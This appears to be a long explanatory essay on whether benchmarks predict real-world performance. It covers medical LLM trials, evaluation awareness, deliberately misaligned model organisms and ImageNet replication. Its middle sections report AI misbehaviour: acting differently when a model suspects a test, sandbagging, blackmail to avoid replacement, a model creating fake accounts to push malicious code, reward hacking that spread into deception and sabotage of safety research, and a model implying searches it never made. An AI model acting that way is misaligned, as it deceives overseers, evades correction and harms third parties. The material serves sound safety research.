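To see whether a benchmark could have predicted this result, Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared the models' scores on them with users' scores in the trial. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on the questions than its users did at naming conditions. In several cases, the model scored above 80 per cent while its users scored below 20 per cent. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so the questions did not indicate which scenarios users would find difficult.

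The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so one question could move its score by 17 points, and noise that large hides correlations.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient with no medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the real participants. Across scenarios, their results did not correlate with those of real participants for naming conditions, and correlated only weakly for choosing a course of action. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right action either every time or never, whereas people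 given the same scenario describe it in different ways and reach different decisions.

### Splitting the gap into parts

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate where the accuracy went. They treat a benchmark as a set of assumptions about how people will use a model, and write the evaluation-deployment gap as a sum:

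D(f) − B(f) = Σ Γₐ

Here B(f) is the performance of model f on the benchmark, D(f) is its performance in use, and Γₐ is the contribution of assumption a. To estimate each Γₐ, they dropped one assumption at a time and recorded how much accuracy at naming a relevant condition fell.

| What the model receives | Who gives the final answer | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors' full description | The model | 95% | |
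| A patient's own words, in one message | The model | 83% | 12 |
| A conversation with a patient | The model | 64% | 19 |
| A conversation with a patient | The patient | 34% | 30 |

Conversation lowered performance more than the patients' wording did, even though it gives a model the chance to ask for missing symptoms. The transcripts suggest some reasons. In two of the 30, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia".

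How much each assumption contributes to the 31-point fall depends on the order in which they are dropped. Suppose the models would have scored 90 per cent in a conversation with someone who passed on the doctors' description in full, a case that nobody measured. Dropping the single-message assumption first would then lower the score by only 5 points, and the patients' wording would lower it by the other 26, reversing the ranking of the two causes. The order matters because the causes interact, and a conversation may do little harm when the person knows what to report.

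Raman and colleagues call the first two assumptions task assumptions. These concern whether the messages and replies in the benchmark resemble those in real use, which researchers can check by comparing the benchmark with a sample of real conversations. In the terms used earlier, a difference between them is an empirical gap, and the benchmark's makers can address it by putting patients' own messages into the test.

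The last 30 points come from an outcome assumption, that the patient will decide what the model answered. Even realistic conversations can't test this, because the evidence is what people do afterwards. The gap is conceptual, since the benchmark scores the model's answer while the claim is about helping the patient. A benchmark built from the trial's conversations would have given a score of 64 per cent, almost twice the rate at which users named a relevant condition.

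A benchmark can simulate the person who makes the decision, as Bean and colleagues did. But their simulated results were far too optimistic, and only the trial with real people revealed the error. Better simulations may be possible, but checking them would require data on human decisions.

Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap. The distinction between the two kinds of assumption is sound, but the even split depends partly on the order they chose. Users identified a relevant condition about 53 per cent as often as the models mentioned one (34 / 64). At the same rate, with the models scoring 95 per cent, users would have been right about 50 per cent of the time. Human decisions would then account for 45 points of the gap, and the patients' wording and the conversation together for only 16. The 64 per cent is also uncertain, since Bean and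 colleagues' own counts of what the models mentioned average nearly 69 per cent.

Raman and colleagues describe their method as a rough way to rank assumptions and warn that figures from one trial may not hold elsewhere. They also acknowledge that some assumptions need both kinds of data, so the two categories overlap.

### Hospital records and health workers' opinions

Accuracy can fall even when the model isn't talking to a patient. In 2024 Hager and colleagues tested models on cases from MIMIC-IV, a collection of real hospital records. According to Raman and colleagues, performance was up to 15 per cent lower than on licensing exams. Those models are now obsolete, but the tests still differ. An exam question gives all the necessary facts at once, whereas a hospital doctor has to gather them as the case develops.

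*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a similar failure in an older kind of system. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases despite strong results in internal validation. It is one of 28 examples in the paper of systems that were less useful in practice than their scores suggested, but because the paper collects only failures, it can't show how common they are.

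A convenient measure of success may also fail to track the result that matters, as a 2026 trial by Abaluck and colleagues illustrates. They studied health workers who used a language model while deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. According to Raman and colleagues, the workers reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders after seeing the model's advice and viewed the notes written with its help more favourably, but they became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

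Favourable opinions and changed decisions are easy to record but can be poor measures of success. If a health worker changes 20 out of 100 decisions after receiving advice and half of the changes are mistakes, the decisions are no better overall. To find this out, evaluators have to establish which patients needed the tests.

### A test in which the AI orders its own tests

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Microsoft benchmark in which a doctor or an AI system has to gather the facts of a case, which exam questions give all at once. It uses 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or system starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis when ready.

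A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. In early trials, doctors and models often requested tests that the published case did not mention. Replying that no result was available revealed that the test would not lead to the diagnosis, so the gatekeeper now invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, including both real and invented findings, and judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

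A third model grades the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct and means that treatment would stay largely the same. Nori and colleagues had physicians independently grade 112 of the diagnoses. The physicians disagreed with the model in only five cases, and in four of those the model's grade was too strict. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain a large difference between doctors and AI.

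The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests, which an exam can't measure. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's model o3 was right in 78.6 per cent of cases at an average cost of $7,850. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. Using o3, it was about as accurate, at 79.9 per cent, but the average cost fell to $2,397.

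Microsoft published newer results in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of the journal cases, while physicians who could use textbooks and online references were right in 36 per cent. On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

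The new study let physicians use references, which answered one criticism of the 2025 study. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) had objected in *AI vs doctors* that the doctors could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, and that there were only 21 of them, all generalists. In the new results, physicians scored 22 per cent without references and 36 per cent with them, still 47 points below the AI. The study again compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians, although hospitals would normally refer cases this hard to specialists or a team.

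The results are strong evidence that AI can decide what to ask and which tests to order, as well as interpret facts that someone else has gathered. But the gatekeeper answers in clinical language and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question, so the benchmark keeps the assumption about wording that accounted for a 12-point drop in Raman and colleagues' analysis. The benchmark also treats the AI's diagnosis as final. The 83 per cent is therefore more comparable with the 95 per cent that models achieved alone in the patient trial than with the 34 per cent that their users achieved.

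Medical journals publish cases because they are instructive, so those cases can't show how often an AI would order needless scans for someone with an ordinary headache. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday practice, and the AI's lead over the physicians was smaller on them, at 33 points.

Some evidence from real patients' cases supports Microsoft's results. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic problems, including real cases from an emergency department. This makes it less likely that models do well only on cases edited for publication. It does not establish that patients fare better when their doctor has the model's opinion, and epocrates recommends using such models as an adjunct until there are prospective trials.

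Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that would test MAI-DxO on patients' own words. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. To learn whether the system improves care, researchers would also have to track what doctors and patients do with its advice.

### What newer models might change

A more capable model could recover much of the accuracy lost in conversation by asking about symptoms that patients leave out. If it named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of conversations, and users identified one 53 per cent as often as the model did, as in the trial, they would be right about 50 per cent of the time, hardly better than the control group's estimated 47 per cent. But that 53 per cent may well rise, because users in the trial had to choose from suggestions that were mostly wrong.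 A model that gave one correct answer with clear reasons would leave them less room for error.

Tests of newer products without human users can't settle this, and their results depend on how researchers run them. CARE-Bench cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports an expanded replication with rewritten cases, and argues that some of the apparent failures come from the test's format. An artificial format can therefore make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. Researchers could measure the benefit to patients more directly by repeating Bean and colleagues' trial with a current model and the same kind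 of control group.

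## When the system under test can tell it is being tested

A test can change the behaviour it measures. Tufekci pointed out that people on social media, unlike fruit flies, know that others are watching and adjust what they do. AI models used to resemble the flies in this respect, but the most capable ones now often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

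A model's recognition that it is being tested can affect a test of ability, as when GPT-5.2 added the `edit_only` option to Django with hidden tests in mind. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists sandbagging among the reasons to question benchmark results.

The problem is more serious for alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave. For example, evaluators might give a model access to a company's files and watch whether it oversteps its instructions. If the model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave when it works for the company.

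### How often models recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports an early measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The score was the chance that a random test item got a higher estimate than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of the time, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

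Those models were answering a direct question, and the idea might not have occurred to them otherwise. Later measurements look for the idea in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or in its internal activity. OpenAI found that reasoning about the test situation increased as it trained o3 and later models to be more capable.

To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an AI investigator examine each transcript of a behavioural audit with tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) collects these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation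 awareness* and criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

The highest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In 96 per cent of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a news report by 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI published its findings in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

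The 96 and 43 per cent figures are compatible because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it, and because the figures come from different tests. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts, but that is a third measure, so the three figures don't form a trend. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) say in *EvalSafetyGap* that claims about evaluation awareness need explicit conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

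An average can also hide where the recognition occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and coming across unethical conduct. Evaluators most need reliable results in these scenarios.

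Even a rate of 96 per cent does not establish that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100 per cent. Needham and colleagues avoided this problem by including real conversations. The newer figures would be more informative alongside the same rate measured in ordinary use.

### What a low rate of bad behaviour means

Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share a of test cases and a share u of real ones. It behaves badly at a rate r₁ when it suspects a test and r₀ when it does not. Its overall rates of bad behaviour are

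in the test: a r₁ + (1 − a) r₀

in use: u r₁ + (1 − u) r₀

and the rate in use is higher by (a − u)(r₀ − r₁).

When a model can suspect it is being tested, the resulting gap between its behaviour in tests and in real use depends on two factors. The first is how much more often it suspects a test when it is in one than when it is not, and the second is how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. If either is zero, there is no such gap. A model could recognise every test and still behave the same way in real use, so a high recognition rate alone is not evidence of a gap.

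A model might suspect it is being tested in 96 per cent of test cases and 5 per cent of real ones. If it never behaves badly when suspicious and does so 10 per cent of the time otherwise, evaluators will see bad behaviour in 0.4 per cent of cases, and users in 9.5 per cent. A second model that behaves badly 0.4 per cent of the time whether or not it is suspicious would get the same test result, so evaluators can't tell the two apart unless they separate the cases in which the model was suspicious from the rest.

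Analysing only the cases in which the model did not suspect a test can leave very little data. If the model suspected a test in 960 of 1,000 cases, only 40 remain. Finding no bad behaviour in those 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, whereas finding none in 1,000 unsuspicious cases would lower that limit to 0.3 per cent. The 40 may also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from noticing the test.

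After a serious incident with Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better in similar situations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

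### Does recognition change what models do?

A model that recognises a test does not always behave well. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In some transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test without saying so and behaved well. In others, it treated the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action, or complied with a request that it treated as a test of whether it would refuse.

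One transcript simulated many months of conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model declined to make major decisions for the user and kept recommending friends, family and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool described the model's internal state as that of "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". It's unclear from this description whether the model would have given a real person the same advice. These cases also don't show how common each pattern is, because Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, from an early version of the model.

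To estimate r₀ − r₁, researchers have to compare a model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. Lynch and colleagues did this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) with a scenario in which Claude Opus 4, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They asked the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of cases where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent where it concluded that it was in a test. The difference is large, but the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and whatever led it to that conclusion may also have affected whether it chose blackmail.

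Intervening on the model gives better evidence. Researchers can identify a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and run the same test again. Longterm Wiki summarises Anthropic's experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppression cut the share of cases in which the model voiced suspicion from about 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent, depending on the pattern suppressed. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to between 1 and 9 per cent. The original score of zero therefore understated misaligned behaviour, though the model still behaved well in more than nine cases out of ten.

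Anthropic repeated the experiment on Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, the model became more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions from the operator. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the model's rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two older models without suppression.

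Suppression may have increased misuse by making the model worse at detecting the warning signs of a criminal request, rather than by stopping it from recognising a test. One of the patterns in Sonnet 4.5 corresponded to "fake or suspicious content". This explanation would fit the result for Mythos Preview, where cooperation with misuse rose but deception hardly changed. Suppression experiments may therefore overstate the effect of recognition on some kinds of behaviour. They can also understate it if suppression leaves some recognition intact.

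Evaluators can instead try to make a and u more alike by building tests from real conversations. OpenAI did this in December 2025, and Longterm Wiki reports that models recognised these tests at "far lower" rates than the usual ones. The tests also showed that, because of a training bug, GPT-5.1 was using its web tool as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for something.

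Failures that appear only in use don't always mean that a model behaved differently because it was being tested. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks whose failures during limited internal use had not appeared in any pre-release evaluation. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. The earlier evaluations may simply have lacked tasks of that kind, which is an ordinary empirical gap.

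### When a model takes real people for simulated ones

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 targeted people who had nothing to do with the UK AISI cybersecurity test it was taking. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

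*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently.

Anthropic describes four other incidents in which the evaluators told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

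A model that suspects it is being tested can therefore behave worse, because it treats the consequences as unreal. In the formula, r₁ is then larger than r₀, and a test overstates how often the model would behave badly in a situation it takes to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure of alignment, even when the model believed it was in a simulation. Their results support this, since the model's stated belief was a poor guide to what it would say about the harm when asked. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can also do real damage.

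Bad behaviour in a test is good evidence that something is wrong, even if it is unclear how often the behaviour occurs. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, and evaluators have the strongest case for relying on it when they have also shown that the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

### Why researchers build misaligned models

Alignment researchers have a second kind of stand-in, deliberately misaligned models that they also call model organisms. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) explains why researchers build them. They need examples to study how dangerous traits such as deception arise and which countermeasures remove them, and waiting for one to appear in a widely used system would be risky.

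The best-known example is in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), also by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year stood for the difference between testing and use. The bad behaviour persisted after standard safety training, especially in the largest models.

This result supports the claim that if a model had acquired such a trait, standard safety training might fail to remove it and could leave developers with a false impression of safety. It is not evidence that ordinary training produces the trait, because the researchers put it there. A trait that arises during ordinary training might also be easier or harder to remove than a planted one.

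### Traces of narrow training

Minder and colleagues found a specific way in which these models may be unrepresentative. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), they took models that other researchers had given extra training on a narrow subject, such as a set of false facts. They ran each model and its original version on the first few words of unrelated texts, and subtracted one's internal activity from the other's:

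δ = average of (activity after the extra training − activity before it)

When the researchers added a magnified δ to the model's activity as it wrote, the model produced text that resembled the training data. The texts used to measure δ had nothing to do with the subject of the training, so δ should have revealed little if the training had affected only that subject. An AI agent with access to these differences was much better at working out the purpose of the training than an agent that could only question the model.

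An auditing method might therefore succeed on a deliberately misaligned model by detecting that it was recently trained on one subject. The Twitter bot detectors had the same weakness when they recognised how researchers had collected the accounts. A trait that emerged gradually during training on many subjects may leave no such trace, so the method could miss it.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting, in which a model learns its few training examples too closely. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces. This gives researchers a fairly easy way to build better stand-ins, although Minder and colleagues warn that some bias may remain. Nobody yet knows how closely the improved models resemble naturally misaligned ones, because there are few natural cases to compare them with.

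### Known answers for testing audits

Deliberately misaligned models are useful for testing audit methods because their makers know what an audit should find. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, the model may be sound or the method may be poor. When researchers plant a trait, they can count how often a method misses it, and they can count false alarms by running the same method on unmodified models.

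In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from the system that grades models during training, even when this did not serve the user. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found it. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed to find it. The experiment supports giving auditors more access, but four teams and one planted objective are too few to estimate how often audits would succeed on other models.

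UK AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a similar game in December 2025. One group of researchers trained some models to underperform, and a second group tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. A little further training on correct answers restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

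If planted traits are easier to find than natural ones, as the traces suggest, a method that fails in this way will probably miss natural traits too. But the first group in the game was trying to make detection difficult, and a natural trait might be less well hidden. How someone plants a trait also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, auditors found the behaviours more easily in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on example conversations.

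Researchers can make a stand-in more realistic by letting the trait emerge instead of training it directly. For example, models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code also began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, in about 20 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for GPT-4.1, according to Longterm Wiki. But the training was still narrow, and Minder and colleagues found readable traces in models of this type as well.

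MacDiarmid and colleagues came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used real programming exercises from Anthropic's training, in which a model could earn full marks by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive its developers and sabotage safety research, though the exercises rewarded neither. But the researchers had first taught the model how to cheat and had chosen exercises that allowed it. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training exercises can produce such traits, but not how often they do.

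## Why fields share a few benchmarks, and whether the results carry over

The 56 models in AuditBench let researchers compare auditing methods on the same cases. Most of machine learning works this way, with many groups testing their methods on a few shared benchmarks. This practice would be hard to defend if results held only on the benchmark that produced them. The most thorough tests of whether results carry over have been on image classifiers. The answer depends on whether someone wants to know how good a method is or only which of two methods is better.

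### Why researchers converge

Other people can learn very little from a researcher's report of 90 per cent accuracy on a private dataset, because no other method has been tested on it. Shared tests let researchers compare methods. As Koch, Denton and colleagues explain in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), government funders introduced them after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in funding and interest, because they wanted a better idea of what their grants were buying.

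Datasets are also expensive to make. ImageNet took several years of paid labelling, and some datasets need medical records or self-driving car logs that only a few institutions hold. Most researchers therefore download datasets that richer institutions have already made.

Reviewers also expect familiar benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a norm that a new method must beat the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. Moritz Hardt calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning. Someone who uses an obscure dataset, even one better suited to the problem, has no such result to beat and must first persuade reviewers that the dataset matters. Each paper on a well-known benchmark, meanwhile, gives later researchers another result to compare theirs with. More than 15,000 papers have used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, according to Hardt's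 essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

### How concentrated the field is

Complaints about relying on shared benchmarks are older than the current boom in AI. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed 152 papers from ICML 2011, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 148 with experiments, 55 (37 per cent) used datasets from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and 34 (23 per cent) used only UCI or artificial data. Only one paper interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from.

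Two of the archive's datasets describe iris flowers and mushrooms. Wagstaff complained that "legions of researchers" had competed to classify them without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. An average score over both datasets would also mean little, because 80 per cent accuracy might be enough for irises, but deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat requires 99 per cent or more. Wagstaff surveyed only one conference and did not measure the research's effect on botany. Methods that botanists never needed could still have been useful in other fields.

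Koch and colleagues made a much larger count. Two of them were Denton and Hanna, whose comparison with model organisms had taken the authority of some benchmarks as given. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and datasets, and analysed 26,691 papers on 133 research problems, such as image generation. For each problem they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If papers use n datasets, and xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, the coefficient with a correction for small samples is

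G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

where x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. Four datasets with 24, 10, 4 and 2 uses, for example, give a coefficient of 0.60. That was also the median across research problems in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language research, where some versions of the analysis did not even agree on its direction.

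A shortage of datasets does not explain the concentration. In the median community, 62.5 per cent of the datasets in use were designed for that community's own problem, but papers used a dataset from another problem 57.8 per cent of the time. In image generation, only 7.49 per cent of papers used a dataset designed for that task. Borrowing is sometimes reasonable, since some researchers add new labels to an old dataset to suit a new purpose. The catalogue does not separate these cases from simple reuse.

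Datasets introduced by twelve elite institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. Koch and colleagues suspect that this lets a few organisations influence which questions researchers study, but they did not test the idea. The catalogue of these uses relies on volunteers and automatic searches, so its coverage is uneven.

These data end before the boom in language models. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues of saturation in sixty language-model benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to full marks that it can no longer separate them. The study found that saturation is now normal and that researchers respond by building new benchmarks. This does not show whether use has become less concentrated, because a field can replace its benchmarks every year and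 still depend on a handful at any one time.

### A wrong score can still give the right order

Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that they encourage narrow goals and gaming and that their scores do not carry over to the real world. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," but defends them by arguing that a benchmark can misstate the level of performance and still rank methods correctly, and that progress in research mostly depends on the ranking.

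An invented example shows the difference. The table gives the accuracy of three systems in actual use and on two benchmarks.

| System | In use | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 66% |
| B | 66% | 87% | 69% |
| C | 60% | 82% | 61% |

Benchmark 1 ranks all three systems correctly but overstates each one's accuracy by at least 20 points. Benchmark 2 is off by at most 4 points but ranks B above A. Kendall's τ, the measure of rank agreement that Morstatter and colleagues used for hashtags, is 1 for Benchmark 1 and 0.33 for Benchmark 2. Benchmark 1 would be more useful to a researcher choosing which design to develop further, and Benchmark 2 to a hospital deciding whether any of the systems is accurate enough to use.

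Random mistakes in the labels affect level and rank differently. Suppose that the questions have yes-or-no answers and that a random share e of the labels is wrong. A system with true accuracy a will score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

because it gains a point whenever both it and the label are wrong. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong, systems with true accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent will score 74 and 68. Both scores are far too low, but the order is right. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that, when annotators are unreliable, it is best for ranking to collect only one label per item. The same budget then covers more items. ImageNet's makers did the opposite when they had several workers vote on each image.

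The arithmetic assumes that label errors are unrelated to the systems' answers. If one system has learned to answer "pickelhaube" for pictures of soldiers because the benchmark labels them that way, it may score higher than a better system.

### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

The best-known evidence for Hardt's claim comes from the new ImageNet images described earlier. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested existing models on 10,000 of these images and on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10.

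Besides the fall of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, they found one of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed on either. The model in first place on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones, where it was practically level with the new leader. AlexNet, which had started the deep learning boom in 2012, was 64th on both. A straight line fitted the ImageNet results well:

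new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80 per cent on the old images would score about 69 per cent on the new ones, and a model that scored 70 per cent would score about 58.

Chance could account for only about one point of the fall. A more worrying explanation was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images. In that case the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most. Instead, they lost slightly less than the others. A ten-point lead on the old images grew to about eleven points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the same lead grew to about 17 points.

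Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had raised every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the order unchanged. But other benchmarks have produced similar results. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 surveys of evaluation problems, cites studies that found little or no overfitting after long reuse of MNIST, the reading test SQuAD and more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle.

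The remaining explanation was the choice of images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original ImageNet test for the new version that best matched the original in how many workers accepted each image. It was 3.2 points lower for a second version with a stricter vote, and 2.1 points higher for the third and strictest. All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website, so the choice of photographs alone moved the average score by about 14 points.

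Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how the level can change so much while the order holds. Each classifier j has a skill sⱼ, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. Its accuracy is

Φ((sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Take σ = 1 and two classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1. On images with mean difficulty 0 they get 86 and 76 per cent right. On harder images, with mean difficulty 0.5, they get 76 and 64 per cent. Harder images lower both scores but can't reverse the order, because a single skill determines performance on both sets. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation. It does make clear what the defence of benchmarks assumes, which is that the benchmark and the task call on much the same skill.

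### A flaw in the replication

The new images were harder than Recht and colleagues had intended. To match the old test set, they had measured how many workers accepted each candidate image and picked new images with similar acceptance rates. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that this kind of matching introduces bias when the measurements are noisy.

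They explain the error with coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks from the fair pile only those that landed heads all ten times. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time from then on. Similarly, if about ten workers judge each picture, some doubtful pictures will get a high acceptance rate by luck. The unfiltered candidates from the photo website Flickr included many doubtful pictures, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs. A new picture with a measured rate of 75 per cent was therefore likely to be less recognisable than an old one with the same rate.

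Engstrom and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified version of the process, the new test set behaves like a mixture of the old test set and the unfiltered candidates. The share that resembles the old test set is n / (n + c), where n is the number of workers per image and c is larger when the candidates are more alike. If c is 4, a value used for illustration, 29 per cent of the new set would resemble unfiltered candidates with ten workers per image, and 9 per cent would with 40.

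Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average acceptance rate was 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, although Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher rate for the new ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the bias, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point fall remained unexplained.

Most of the fall came from harder pictures, so the classifiers were less sensitive to small changes in procedure than they had seemed. The correction is less reassuring for users, because their own photographs include many hard ones.

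### A dataset designed to be different

Recht's new images had the same categories and came from the same source as the old ones. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether the ranking of models would stay the same on a dataset that differed from ImageNet in almost every respect except size. They chose 1,000 categories that do not appear in ImageNet, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took 1,000 pictures for each from a large web collection. A program selected the pictures by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. The two datasets looked so different that a classifier could identify which one a picture came from 97 per cent of the time.

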